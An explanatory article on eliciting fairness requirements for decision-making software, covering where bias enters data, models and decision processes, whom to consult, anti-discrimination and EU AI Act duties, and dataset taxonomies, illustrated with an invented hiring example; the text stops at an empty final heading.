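# Eliciting fairness requirements from sources of bias in data, models and decision processes

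## What a fairness requirement is and where bias enters

Organisations use software to help decide who gets a loan, extra medical care or a job interview, and some of these systems disadvantage groups of people for no good reason. A fairness requirement states how such a system, or the process around it, must treat people or groups, and how to check that it does. Writing one is part of requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering concerned with working out and recording what a system has to do. *Team Diversity Promotes Software Fairness* (Magalhães, de Souza Santos and colleagues, 2026) describes the search for fairness requirements as identifying possible sources of bias in data, models and decision processes. A team that finds such a source before the system is built can still write a requirement to guard against it.

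### Requirements, principles and measurements

The general standard for the field, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Requirements engineering* (2018), defines a requirement as a specific, unambiguous statement of a need and its constraints and conditions. It defines elicitation as the use of systematic techniques, such as surveys and prototypes, to identify and document the needs of customers and end users. That definition is too narrow for fairness, because someone whose loan application a bank's software turns down did not buy the software and may never see it. *SWEBOK v4*, a 2024 guide to the body of knowledge in software engineering, has a wider list of stakeholders that includes regulators and people whom a successful project could harm. Elicitation for fairness means finding out, before and during a system's design, what the system must do or avoid, and it has to reach those people too.

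"Treat applicants fairly" is a principle, and putting it in a requirements document does not make it a requirement. In *Towards Systematic Specification and Verification of Fairness Requirements*, Ramadan, Ruohonen and colleagues (2025) examine a sample sentence in which a loan system must treat applicants fairly regardless of their financial background. Fair treatment could refer to approval rates or to an error rate. "Financial background" could cover income, employment history or place of residence, and the sentence does not account for the lending law that applies. Read literally, it would also stop the bank from considering whether applicants can repay. Ramadan and colleagues want a well-specified requirement to state whom it protects, which characteristics should not normally lead to different treatment in that context, which attributes the system may use for good reason even if outcomes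 then differ between groups, and which notion of fairness applies.

*A Gray Literature Study on Fairness Requirements in AI-enabled Software Engineering* (Nguyen, Boufaied and de Souza Santos, 2025) describes fairness requirements as explicit, context-dependent and verifiable statements.

Measuring bias in a finished system is different from setting a fairness requirement. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica showed that COMPAS, a program that scores people's risk of reoffending, had unequal error rates across groups. Northpointe, its developer, replied that COMPAS was fair by other measures: equal accuracy and predictive parity (roughly, a high-risk score is right equally often in each group). Both sides had measured something real, and more measurement could not settle which measure mattered. A fairness condition agreed before anyone used the program might have settled it, or would at least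 have moved the dispute to a time when the design was easy to change. ISO/IEC's *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021), a technical report from two international standards bodies, accordingly calls for choosing the characteristics, measures and allowable difference between groups before testing.

### Bias and justified differentiation

ISO/IEC define bias broadly, as any systematic difference in the treatment of some objects, people or groups compared with others. Every classifier is biased in this sense, since one that treated all inputs alike would put them all in the same class. ISO/IEC's example of a bias that can be fair is a university that hires people with relevant qualifications far more often than their share of the population would suggest. The policy is fair as long as the university's definition of "relevant" does not itself discriminate. A policy of rejecting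 every candidate would be unbiased in this sense but still unfair to qualified candidates.

A team therefore looks for something narrower than bias in the ISO/IEC sense. A bias source is a point in the data, the model or the decision process where a systematic and unjustified disadvantage can arise. The most important word in that definition is "unjustified", and its meaning depends on the decision. Ramadan and colleagues note that a licensing authority may refuse to let blind people take a driving test. Age is a poor reason to reject a job applicant but can be an important factor in choosing a medical treatment.

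Bias is harder to judge when a feature looks like a measure of merit. ISO/IEC describe a program for reviewing CVs that favours years of continuous service and so marks down carers who return to work after a break. A sensitive characteristic is an attribute, such as sex, race, age or disability, on which unequal treatment is unlawful or unwanted. Continuous service is not one, but where women take most of the career breaks it is a proxy for sex, meaning a recorded feature that carries information about a sensitive characteristic. Whether the preference is justified depends on whether an unbroken record helps predict how well someone will do this particular job, and a team can ask the employer about that before writing any code.

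### Three places of entry

Data can introduce bias even when nobody has written a prejudiced rule. In *Software Fairness*, Brun and Meliou (2018) cite E-Verify, the US government system that employers can use to check whether new employees are allowed to work. Errors were more common in the Department of Homeland Security's records than in the Social Security Administration's. Rejection rates were 30 times higher for naturalised citizens than for natural-born ones, and 50 times higher for legal nonimmigrants.

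The model can add bias of its own. Brun and Meliou report an experiment with a decision-tree learner, a program that builds a chain of yes-or-no questions from data. Researchers constrained the learner not to discriminate by gender. On one dataset, this change to the learning method significantly increased discrimination by race, even though the data stayed the same.

A requirement can itself introduce bias into the decision process. In an experiment, Magalhães and colleagues gave pairs of students a list of user stories for a fictional bank. A user story is a one-sentence requirement of the form "As a (role), I want (function), so that (benefit)". In one of them, a loan officer wants to flag applicants from low-income neighbourhoods for additional scrutiny. Even if the bank's credit model were unbiased, those applicants would face more questions and more occasions for refusal than others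 with the same score. This is a reason to examine the requirements a client brings as well as look for missing ones.

ISO/IEC classify bias slightly differently, as data bias, bias from engineering decisions and human cognitive bias, which contributes to the other two. Classifying bias by where it enters is more practical when searching for it, because human judgement enters at particular points, when someone labels the data, picks the features or reads the score. ISO/IEC also warn that a system is likely to have several sources of bias at once, and that an analysis that detects one is unlikely to uncover the rest.

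Standards bodies are now formalizing this vocabulary. DIN's *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026) is the English version of a draft European standard for use with the EU's AI Act. It covers bias in data and bias from algorithm design choices.

### An invented example

A hypothetical company receives 10,000 job applications a year, 3,000 from women and 7,000 from men. In each group, 20% are qualified, or 600 women and 1,400 men. Two hundred applicants declare a disability. The company trains a model on records of whom its recruiters invited to interview in the past. Whether an applicant was invited is the label, the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict. The model scores each new application, and a recruiter sees the score and decides whether to invite the applicant.

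Bias could enter this system through the data, the model and the decision process. If past recruiters undervalued applications from women, the labels reflect that, and the model learns to predict the recruiters' choices, which may be a poor guide to the applicants' ability. The developers might let the model reward unbroken employment. The recruiters using the system might follow a score even when the application contradicts it, a tendency known as automation bias.

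Two rates describe the outcome. The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the favourable decision, here an invitation. The true positive rate is the share of a group's *qualified* members who receive it. In the notation of probability, with A for the group:

- selection rate = P(invited | A)
- true positive rate = P(invited | qualified, A)

Suppose one year at the invented company turns out like this:

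| Invented figures | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 3,000 | 7,000 |
| Qualified | 600 | 1,400 |
| Invited | 240 | 700 |
| Invited and qualified | 210 | 630 |
| Selection rate | 8% | 10% |
| True positive rate | 35% | 45% |

A qualified woman had a 35% chance of an interview and a qualified man had a 45% chance. These are the true positive rates, and the selection rates can change without affecting them. If the recruiters had invited 60 more women, none of them qualified, the selection rates would have matched at 10% but the true positive rates would not have changed. A team therefore has to specify which rate its fairness requirement refers to.

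"Give everyone an equal chance" would be a principle for this company. A requirement might be that, in each year, the true positive rates of women and men, calculated from the recruiters' final invitations, must lie within five percentage points of each other. The company in the table fails this requirement by a wide margin. However, its records show only whom recruiters invited, not who was qualified. Someone has to assess qualifications separately, including those of rejected applicants, or the rate will only compare new decisions with old ones.

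If 20% of the 200 applicants with a declared disability are also qualified, that is 40 people, and one invitation more or less changes their true positive rate by 2.5 points. A team that cares about this group will therefore need conditions on the process as well as on the rates, for instance that applicants can complete the online form with a screen reader.

### The case for starting early, and its limits

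Brun and Meliou made the best-known argument in software engineering for addressing fairness early in development. They compare fairness to security and quality, which engineers have learned to pursue from requirements through design, testing and maintenance, because systems rarely turn out secure when engineers leave security until the end. Biased data can cause unfair behaviour, they argue, but so can ambiguous or incomplete requirements, poor design, programming errors and unforeseen interactions between components, and better learning algorithms will not fix these other causes. Their paper is a call to action that rests largely on the analogy with security, and few researchers took it up for some years. A later survey with the same title, *Software Fairness* (2022), found only about three papers that had formalised or defined fairness as a requirement or a measure. Most software engineering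 research on fairness dealt with mitigation, design or testing.

Farahani, Pasquale and colleagues (2021) argue in *On Adaptive Fairness in Software Systems* that concerns people usually blame on algorithms or data often result from a lack of explicit fairness requirements. Ramadan and colleagues make much the same argument, as do Magalhães and colleagues. None of the three groups counted how many failures in a known set began this way, so their claims about frequency are best read as informed opinion.

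The closest thing to a count of why systems violate fairness requirements comes from Nguyen and colleagues, who searched the web in July 2025 for non-academic writing on the subject, such as industry reports and blog posts. They kept 65 sources and drew 231 passages on causes from them. The main causes they identify are unrepresentative data, the design of algorithms and models, human judgement, and gaps in evaluation and transparency. The passages record what people wrote about failures, and many were not based on an investigation. Missing requirements are not among the main causes, but they can contribute to the causes that are listed. For example, a requirement on the training data could have ruled out unrepresentative data.

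A 2019 study found that an algorithm widely used in US hospitals underestimated how ill Black patients were compared with equally sick white patients. The algorithm predicted who needed extra care, using past health care costs as a stand-in for medical need. Its developers had to choose that stand-in before training the model, so they could have asked then whether less money is spent on some patients than on others who are equally ill. However, the study found the bias when hospitals were already using the algorithm.

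Many biases become visible only once data and a model exist. For example, the decision tree became worse on race when researchers constrained it on gender, which no interview with a client would have predicted. Brun and Meliou concede that good requirements and design cannot prevent every cause of bias, so they also want testing. Farahani and colleagues add that people often understand fairness requirements better after deployment. They imagine an online supermarket that starts with a single rule, equal access to items for all shoppers. A pandemic brings stockpiling and long queues, so the supermarket gives elderly shoppers priority from 10 a.m. to 1 p.m. on working days. When stocks run low, it caps each shopping trip at 20 items. Then the government rules that shops must sell health-related items without restriction, which conflicts with both of the newer rules. Before launch, a careful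 team might have thought of the elderly shopper with a poor internet connection, but it would hardly have foreseen the rest.

This is a strong argument for doing elicitation more than once, but the team should still start early, because the first round helps determine what data later rounds can use. For example, if the invented company never asks applicants about disability, nobody can later compute a rate for disabled applicants. The team should then repeat the work when the data arrive, when a first model exists, and after deployment whenever circumstances change. ISO/IEC list several such changes, including new users or markets, a drift in the relation between inputs and outcomes, and shifts in social norms.

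In each round, the team sets the scope, chooses who takes part, lists the groups and characteristics at risk, and looks for sources of bias in the data, the model and the decision process. It uses checklists and scenarios to help catch what the first search missed. It then turns the findings into testable requirements and judges whether it has found enough.

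## Setting the scope and choosing who takes part

A team looking for sources of bias first has to decide where to look, which depends on what the system is for. The invented company wants to find people who would do the job well without its recruiters having to read 10,000 applications closely. If it describes its project as "a model that scores job applications", it leaves out that purpose and names only one way to achieve it. The company could also give every recruiter the same short list of criteria, or ask applicants for a small sample of work.

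In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) use "solutionism trap" to mean failing to notice that the best answer to a problem may not involve technology. They argue that a team that starts from a model and works outwards never gets to ask whether to build it. The trap is one of five errors they trace to abstraction, the habit in computer science of describing a system by its inputs and outputs and ignoring what surrounds it. In their view, fairness is a property of a whole system such as hiring or criminal justice, not of software alone.

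They name two situations in which a team should hesitate to build a system. One is an ongoing political dispute over what counts as fair, because code fixes a single answer while the dispute keeps changing. The other is a setting so complex or poorly understood that an approximate model is as likely to make things worse as better.

People's decisions can be biased too. Selbst and colleagues accept that the unaided judgments of probation officers and judges leave plenty of room for bias, which is why people proposed risk scores. The fair comparison is with the existing process, so the invented company should find out how its recruiters treat women and men today before it decides. It should also write down in advance what would make it stop. One reason would be finding no measure of who is qualified apart from the recruiters' own past choices, in which case the company might do better with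 the list of criteria.

### Where the system ends

Developers usually evaluate a model by comparing its outputs with the labels. Selbst and colleagues point out that nobody can define fairness at this level, because the comparison takes the data as given. A team that also examines the data can question the labels and compare groups, but it still leaves out whoever acts on the model's output. Selbst and colleagues call this omission the framing trap.

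Their main example is the risk score that US judges see when they decide whether to release a defendant before trial. The score predicts whether the defendant will miss a court date, but the judge chooses between release, bail and detention, which is the outcome that matters to the defendant. Judges follow the scores only some of the time. A developer might guarantee that racial disparity will stay below some percentage if courts use its thresholds, but that guarantee may not hold when judges depart from the scores. It may be worthless if a judge overrides the score more readily for some kinds of defendant than for others.

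The same thing can happen at the invented company. Suppose the model recommends 300 of the 3,000 women and 700 of the 7,000 men, which is 10% of each group. The recruiters then turn down 60 of the recommended women and invite everyone else, so the company invites 240 women (8%) and 700 men (10%). A test of the model alone would show equal selection rates and miss the bias in the recruiters' decisions.

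Bias can also enter before the model receives any data, such as when the company writes an advertisement, decides where to place it and designs the application form. An applicant who gives up on the form will be missing from the data, so nobody analysing it will find her. Drawing the process as a diagram is one way to identify such steps.

Selbst and colleagues concede that no team can study everything. They suggest drawing a boundary that includes at least one technical element and one social element, such as an institution or a human decision, and stating clearly which parts the team examined. The invented company might set its scope from when an applicant opens the form to when a recruiter sends an invitation. Its documents should then state that nobody has checked the advertising or the interviews.

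A boundary drawn before launch can go out of date, because a new tool changes the behaviour of the people around it. Selbst and colleagues call the failure to foresee this the ripple effect trap. Judges may defer to a score because it looks rigorous, or resist it because a private company made it, and their response may change after they have seen hundreds of scores. The tool can also change the aim of the process. Scores used in sentencing estimate how dangerous someone is, which favours locking people up to prevent crimes over other purposes of punishment, such as rehabilitation. In hiring, a recruiter might start looking for a high score instead of promise.

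A team that buys a finished product also takes on a boundary that someone else set. Selbst and colleagues warn of a portability trap, in which designers reuse a tool built for one social setting in another where its assumptions fail. Some methods for making models fair assume that the recorded data are close to the facts that matter, while others assume that groups are, on the whole, alike in their ability to do the task. The invented company's labels record past invitations, so the first kind of method would treat the recruiters' old preferences as the truth about applicants.

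Selbst and colleagues argue from cases and from the sociology of technology, and did not test whether teams that draw a wider boundary find more sources of bias. The arithmetic in the example of the recruiter who overrides the model shows that a guarantee about a model can fail, but not how often it does.

### Whom to ask

Recruiters use the invented system. The people it could harm include every applicant, people who abandon the form, and people who hear about the scoring and don't apply.

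Whom a team consults affects which kind of fairness it ends up with. Expecting mathematics to settle a dispute like the one over COMPAS is part of what Selbst and colleagues call the "formalism trap". They argue that the choice of a definition of fairness depends on what an error does to someone. In CV screening, wrongly rejecting a candidate ends that person's chances, while wrongly passing one gives the employer a little extra work at the interview. In criminal justice, the worse error may be the false positive, which keeps someone in jail. Developers who consult only people they already know become what Selbst and colleagues call "accidental kingmakers", because they unintentionally decide whose concerns count.

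Developers know which fields the model receives and what happens to a blank one, but they are less likely to know what a blank means in someone's life. Some also confuse fairness with accuracy. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos, 2025) reports interviews with 26 people who work on AI systems. One researcher gave a passable definition of fairness, but when asked for an example from his work, he described a COVID-19 dataset and said that a model with accuracy above 80% was fair. Only the request for an example exposed his misunderstanding, which is a good reason to ask about particular incidents.

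Domain experts, here recruiters and the managers who will employ the new staff, can explain which criteria matter for the job. One data scientist told Boufaied and colleagues about meeting a finance department to define requirements, such as excluding "special abilities" as a feature. However, the invented company's recruiters also made the decisions that became the labels, so their picture of a good applicant may contain the bias that the team is looking for.

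A lawyer can correct a developer's idea of what the law demands. Under a US regulatory guideline, a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's. The invented company's rates of 8% and 10% just meet it. Selbst and colleagues explain that the guideline is only the first step in a legal test. The employer may next have to show that its selection method is related to the job and consistent with business necessity, and can still lose if it refused an equally effective method that discriminates less. A developer who knew only the 80% figure would have no reason to keep evidence for those later steps. But a lawyer may have little to say about treatment that is lawful and still unfair.

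Applicants know things nobody inside the company does, such as which question on the form they could not answer truthfully. They usually can't see why the company rejected them or whether it treated others differently, so their accounts need checking against records.

These are questions that the invented company could ask before it builds anything:

| Whom to ask | Question | What the answer could reveal |
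|---|---|---|
| Developer | Which fields will the model receive, and who chose them? | Proxies that nobody chose deliberately |
| Recruiter | Describe the last application you found hard to decide. What settled it? | Unwritten criteria behind the labels |
| Manager | Which listed qualification did a good recent employee lack? | Criteria that don't predict performance |
| Lawyer | If someone challenged a rejection, what would the company have to show? | Records that the system must keep |
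| Rejected applicant | What did the form leave out about your experience? | Missing or misleading data |
| Person who uses a screen reader | Please try to complete the form. Where do you get stuck? | Exclusion before the model is involved |

### How practitioners collect fairness requirements

Boufaied and colleagues' interviews give some idea of how far ordinary practice is from this. They recruited interviewees through personal contacts and an open call on LinkedIn, and did not mention fairness in the invitation, to avoid attracting only people who already cared about it. The interviewees had worked on projects in 23 countries and averaged about four and a half years of experience. Most worked in teams of four to twelve. The interviews lasted about 45 minutes, and the researchers sorted the answers into themes, counting some people under several.

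Eleven of the 26 said their teams collected fairness requirements by working on data, which included plotting distributions, removing outliers and balancing classes. Ten described talking to stakeholders or experts. Only one, a data science manager, used fairness metrics to find out what was needed.

Much of the data work tries to correct bias rather than elicit fairness requirements. A team that balances its classes acts on an unwritten assumption about what fairness needs, and it can correct imbalances only among the people in the dataset. Some of the reported requirements hardly concern people. One interviewee's example was that a model should predict traffic levels consistently across all types of road.

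Most of those consulted were supervisors, clients, colleagues or other departments. In the answers that Boufaied and colleagues quote, no one mentions asking the people a system would evaluate.

Ten interviewees said that their organisations had no official documentation of fairness requirements. Sixteen did not consider fairness when it conflicted with performance, usability or deadlines, and sixteen put functional features ahead of it. The data science manager said that fairness would lose priority "unless fairness was explicitly framed as a product requirement". This is one person's view, but it is a practical reason to write fairness requirements down.

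The real situation may be worse than these numbers indicate. The interviewers explained fairness to participants who did not know the term, and those participants' later answers improved. People also tend to overstate how much they do for causes that everyone approves of. On the other hand, the sample had few people from large companies, which may have teams and review boards for fairness.

Nguyen and colleagues found a similar neglect of early-stage work in their study of non-academic writing. Starting from the top 100 results of each of four searches, they drew 686 passages. Of the 202 on managing fairness requirements, 55 were about model training and reducing bias in models, 31 about monitoring, 30 about data, and only 14 about requirements and policy principles. Two coders agreed fairly well on the classifications (a Cohen's kappa of 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement). These counts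 measure what people publish, which may differ from what they do.

Academic research has the same gap. Voria, Sellitto and colleagues (2025), in *A Catalog of Fairness-Aware Practices in Machine Learning Engineering*, reviewed 135 studies and found 16 with something useful on eliciting and analysing requirements, compared with 55 on preparing data and 51 on verifying models. Their search required the word "pipeline", which probably favoured technical papers. Because they are a separate group, their review still adds some support to the interviews and the web study, which were both done by the same three researchers.

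### Whether the team's composition matters

Members of the development team also take part in elicitation, and they may notice different things. Magalhães and colleagues tested this with the fictional bank whose loan officer wanted extra scrutiny for applicants from low-income neighbourhoods. They randomly assigned 54 software engineering and computer science students to 27 pairs. Each pair spent about an hour on 24 user stories, in a task adapted from an earlier experiment on user personas. Eight stories promoted fair treatment, eight risked unfairness and eight were neutral. Three outside reviewers had agreed on these categories, which the students did not see. The pairs scored each story from 1 (very low priority, or do not implement) to 4 (high priority) and explained their scores in writing.

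Afterwards the students filled in private demographic forms. Magalhães and colleagues looked at which characteristics would give groups of comparable size and settled on sexual orientation. Thirteen pairs had at least one LGBTQIA+ member and fourteen had none. The averages per pair were as follows:

| Average number of stories per pair | LGBTQ-diverse pairs (13) | Other pairs (14) |
|---|---|---|
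| Fairness-aligned, scored 4 | 1.69 | 2.21 |
| Fairness-risking, scored 1 | 5.23 | 4.29 |
| Pro-fairness choices (sum of the rows above, out of 16) | 6.92 | 6.50 |
| Fairness-aligned, scored 2 or 3 | 5.54 | 5.00 |
| Fairness-risking, scored 2 or 3 | 1.31 | 2.29 |
| Wrong-way choices (aligned scored 1, or risking scored 4) | 2.15 | 2.29 |

The LGBTQ-diverse pairs each rejected almost one more risky story on average, but gave top priority to fewer of the stories that promoted fairness. Overall, they averaged 0.42 more pro-fairness choices out of 16. Changing six of the 208 scores that these pairs gave to the relevant stories would have removed that difference.

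Despite the gap in rejections, the LGBTQ-diverse pairs approved about as many risky stories as the other pairs did. Subtracting the rejected and middle-scored stories from eight leaves about one and a half risky stories per pair with top priority in both groups. The LGBTQ-diverse pairs rejected outright some stories to which the other pairs gave a 2 or a 3. That could matter in a real project, where a middle score might keep a bad feature on the list. But a middle score is not always a mistake. In one story, a customer with little credit history wants the bank to consider alternative data, which might help that customer but might also bring in new proxies.

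The written reasons differed somewhat. LGBTQ-diverse pairs referred more to inclusion and discrimination, while the other pairs gave more weight to the project's value and scope. The reasons also overlapped a lot. Some pairs in both groups mentioned profit, and some in both rejected discriminatory features.

*Team Diversity Promotes Software Fairness* reports an experiment in which no one built any software, and the design cannot support the causal claim in the title. The researchers formed the groups after the task, and the pairs may have differed in gender, race, background or interest in fairness. The researchers ran no inferential test, so the averages cannot show whether chance produced the differences, yet the paper calls the difference in wrong-way choices "not statistically significant". The study also defined team diversity by one characteristic. A man and a woman who were both heterosexual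 counted as non-diverse, whatever else set them apart, while two LGBTQIA+ students would have counted as diverse. Nor can the design separate the effect of a mixed pair from the views of its individual members.

The data support a narrower claim, that pairs with an LGBTQIA+ member in this sample of students rejected more of the risky stories on average. Magalhães and colleagues disclaim statistical generalisation and call for larger replications. The students also judged stories that someone else had written, but much of elicitation is noticing requirements that nobody has written yet. There may be good reasons to want a diverse team, but this experiment doesn't show that such a team can replace asking the people affected.

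### Whether consulting affected people changes the requirements

People without AI expertise can say quite precisely what they want from a system. In *I think this is fair* (2025), researchers gave 26 lay participants a prototype tool and a credit-rating scenario. The participants chose which features to protect, which fairness metrics to apply to them and how much unfairness to accept. They tended to set strict limits, which varied from person to person, and wanted to customise the metrics. Some changed their ranking of the features as they went on.

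*Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026) examines how affected people create their own fairness criteria. It cites earlier research in which affected people's ideas of fairness often differed from what AI experts do in practice. If that is right, a team of experts working alone will probably miss some requirements.

This is evidence that affected people ask for different things. Neither study was designed to compare requirements written with and without their help, or to track what a development team did with the answers. Consultation plausibly changes requirements, but probably only when someone has the authority to act on what people say.

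Because people's priorities shift as they think, the invented company should speak to applicants at least twice and show them the draft requirements the second time. It should also expect requests that it cannot test. For example, disabled applicants might ask for a true positive rate within one percentage point of everyone else's, but their group is too small for anyone to check that. The team would have to explain this and work out with them what to check instead.

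Strict but varied limits also mean no single number will satisfy everybody. Farahani and colleagues note that prioritizing a protected group can look fair to some people and discriminatory to those who don't benefit. In their notation, each detailed fairness requirement includes the stakeholder, the policy and the resources the policy governs. The invented company could likewise record who proposed its five-point limit and which applicants wanted a tighter one.

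## Listing the groups and characteristics at risk with law and domain taxonomies

The people a team consults will mostly name at-risk groups that they belong to or have seen treated badly, so the team also needs a list that does not depend on who agreed to an interview. It can start with anti-discrimination law, which sets the characteristics the team must include. It can then use a domain taxonomy, an organised list of the sensitive characteristics or bias sources known in a field such as lending or health care.

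### Protected characteristics

Which characteristics the law protects depends on the country and the kind of decision. Britain's Equality Act 2010 protects nine: age, disability, gender reassignment, marriage and civil partnership, pregnancy and maternity, race, religion or belief, sex, and sexual orientation. The US federal law against age discrimination in employment covers only people aged 40 and over, so a 25-year-old rejected as too young has no claim under it. EU employment law protects the young as well as the old. The EU's rules on race and sex apply to both employment and lending, but its rules on age, disability, religion and sexual orientation apply to employment and not to lending. Many member states go further in their own law. The invented company therefore can't just copy a bank's list, even if the bank is in the same country.

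In *Fairness in AI*, Giannopoulos, Psalla and colleagues (2024) introduce EU and US anti-discrimination law before presenting definitions of fairness and criteria for choosing between them. This order makes sense because most definitions of fairness compare groups, so someone must first specify the groups.

A legal list of protected characteristics is a minimum. Caring for a relative is not one of the nine characteristics protected in British law, yet a program that marks down career breaks hurts carers. The law may still treat this as indirect discrimination, where a rule that looks neutral puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without sufficient justification. Women take most of the career breaks in many workplaces, so a woman might have a claim. But a team that wants to protect all carers has to add them to its own list. Some legal lists are open-ended. Article 14 of the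 European Convention on Human Rights ends its list with "other status", which lets courts recognise characteristics it does not name.

### From legal duties to data fields

Legal modelling, as Magalhães and colleagues describe it, takes duties from regulation and policy and maps protected attributes to the components of a system. It is meant to help a developer who knows that the law protects religion but must decide what to do with a column called "voluntary work".

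A team can do a simple version of this with a table. For each protected characteristic, it writes down where the system records it and which other fields could carry it. Part of the invented company's table might look like this:

| Characteristic | Does the invented company record it? | Other fields that may carry it |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | Yes, on the form | First name, gaps in employment |
| Age | Yes, as a date of birth | Year of graduation, years of experience |
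| Disability | Only if the applicant declares it | Gaps in employment, requests for adjustments |
| Race | No | Name, postcode, languages spoken |
| Religion or belief | No | Name, school, voluntary work |

Even if the company deleted the sex field, the model could still treat women differently because first names and employment gaps would remain in the data. The company has no record of applicants' religion, so it cannot compute a selection rate for Muslim applicants. It could ask applicants for their religion, under legal conditions discussed below. Or it could set requirements for the process, for example that the model receives no names and that recruiters give voluntary work at a mosque the same credit as similar work elsewhere.

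The last column contains guesses. The team can test them when the data arrive, but only for characteristics that it records somewhere. This is another reason to make the table early.

Not every legal duty should be reduced to a comparison of two rates. In *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems*, Sargeant and Magnusson (2024) draw on UK law to criticise machine-learning research for relying too narrowly on gaps in predictions or outcomes as evidence of discrimination. A gap may have a lawful justification, and an employer can treat one person unlawfully even when the overall rates are equal. So the table should also record which rule protects each characteristic and what justification it allows, in wording the company's lawyer has approved.

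### The bias duties in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems that it classes as high-risk, which include software that filters or evaluates job applications. Article 10 requires the provider, roughly the organisation that develops the system, to examine its data for possible biases and take measures to detect, prevent and correct them. The duty covers biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. The Act does not list the characteristics to check, so a team has to work them out from discrimination law and the wider set of fundamental rights.

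*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act, partly because the technical standards that providers need were late. The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to *Rewriting the rules of AI*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the deadlines for high-risk systems were postponed. Hiring systems now have until 2 December 2027, and AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate has until 2 August 2028.

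The consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lets providers of most systems in the Act's list of sensitive uses, including hiring systems, assess their own compliance without a check by an outside body. If a provider has trained and tested a system on data that reflect the setting where people will use it, the law also presumes that the provider has met the requirement in Article 10(4) to take that setting into account. This presumption does not extend to the separate duty to examine the data for bias. The invented company's records of its own past applications come from the right setting, but they still contain whatever preferences its recruiters had.

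To look for bias against a group, a team usually has to know who belongs to it, and data protection law restricts the collection of some of this information. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives extra protection to "special categories" of data. These cover a person's health, race or ethnicity, religion or philosophy, politics, union membership, sex life and sexual orientation, as well as genetic data and any biometric data that serve to identify someone. The EU AI Act's *Article 4a*, which the Omnibus added, allows a provider of a high-risk system to process such data exceptionally, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The provider must meet all of these conditions:

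- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
- The provider limits re-use of the data and protects privacy with state-of-the-art measures, including pseudonyms.
- Only authorised people have access, under a duty of confidentiality, and the provider documents that access.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
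- Its records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not have served.

Sex and age are not special categories, so the invented company can compare women with men under the ordinary rules of the GDPR. A declared disability counts as health data, so the conditions apply to it, and they affect the fairness requirement itself. The company wants to check its invitations every year, but it may have to delete individual disability records once it has corrected a bias, so it should plan to keep only the totals and ask new applicants each year. The ban on access by other parties also seems to rule out sending the records to an outside auditor, so the company should ask its lawyer before writing such an audit into the requirements.

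Article 4a now gives the same permission, under the same conditions, to organisations that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI systems. They may rely on it only for serious biases of the kinds that Article 10 covers, and it does not oblige them to look for bias. The European Union's stated reason for the extension is that bias can also result from how an organisation uses a system. Its data protection authorities had been wary of the extension and, in a January 2026 opinion summarised by the National Law Review, recommended that such processing stay strictly necessary, with a clearly limited scope and robust safeguards. The final text uses the words "strictly necessary" for every type of system. The permission is meant to be available before the high-risk duties apply, so a company preparing for December 2027 need not wait until then to check whether its model disadvantages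 disabled applicants.

### How researchers built a taxonomy from datasets

Lawmakers write their lists for whole areas of life, such as employment. A team might want a narrower list, based on problems already found in systems like its own. The largest attempt to organise this knowledge began with *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris et al., 2022), a survey of the datasets that researchers use to study fairness. Fabris and colleagues wrote a short "data brief" for each dataset, listing the tasks researchers had used it for and the sensitive characteristics it contained. For more than 95% of the datasets, they asked someone who had helped to compile the data or knew it well for corrections. They then turned the results into an ontology, a machine-readable map that links more than 250 datasets to fields of use, machine-learning tasks and sensitive characteristics.

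In their data briefs, Fabris and colleagues counted a characteristic as sensitive if it marked membership of a socially salient group with some legal protection. They sometimes stretched this to include political leaning or education. They left out arbitrary choices, such as sepal width in the Iris dataset. They recorded "geography" whenever a dataset contained any geographical information, even a list of countries, so its appearance under a field of use in the map doesn't mean that anyone found discrimination by place there. They also kept the wording of each dataset's documentation, so race and ethnicity can appear as separate entries.

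A map of this kind records what researchers have studied, which can be narrow. *Fairness Testing* (2022), a survey of work on testing software for bias, lists 18 commonly used datasets. Twelve have sex or gender as a sensitive characteristic, nine have race and three have age. None has disability, religion or sexual orientation.

Even the characteristics that do appear in a list depend partly on which columns researchers happened to examine. *Fairness Testing* lists sex as the sensitive characteristic in German Credit, a widely used dataset about loans. *Bias Begins with Data* (2025), which presents a newer collection of fairness datasets, lists versions of the same data with age. A team that consulted only one of these lists would be prompted to consider sex or age, but not both.

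### Lists for hiring and health care

A team working on hiring can use categorisations of bias sources as well as lists of characteristics. In *Policy advice and best practices on bias and fairness in AI*, Alvarez, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues cite one for algorithmic hiring, published by Fabris and colleagues in 2023, and others for recommender systems and language models. They expect fairness engineering to need approaches specific to each field. Such categorisations are most useful in the next step, finding where bias enters. Dataset collections are much less helpful for identifying the groups at risk. *Bias Begins with Data* includes a hiring dataset, but the data are synthetic and sex is the only sensitive characteristic listed.

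Health care has more datasets. A team could assemble a small list for the field from *Fairness Testing*:

| What the model predicts | Sensitive characteristic listed |
|---|---|
| Need for health care (two datasets) | Race |
| Readmission to hospital, diabetes data | Race |
| Heart health | Age |
| Cardiac arrhythmia | Sex |

A hospital that merged these rows would check for race, age and sex, but nothing would prompt it to ask about patients who are disabled, are pregnant or do not speak the staff's language. These patients have obvious reasons to worry about an automated decision on their care.

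The merged list also would not explain how the harm arises. The developers of the US hospital algorithm that underestimated Black patients' needs would have found race on it. They could have removed race from the model's inputs and still caused the bias by training the model to predict costs. A listed characteristic becomes useful only when the team asks, at each step of the system, what would happen to someone who has it.

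### Recommending characteristics from a user story

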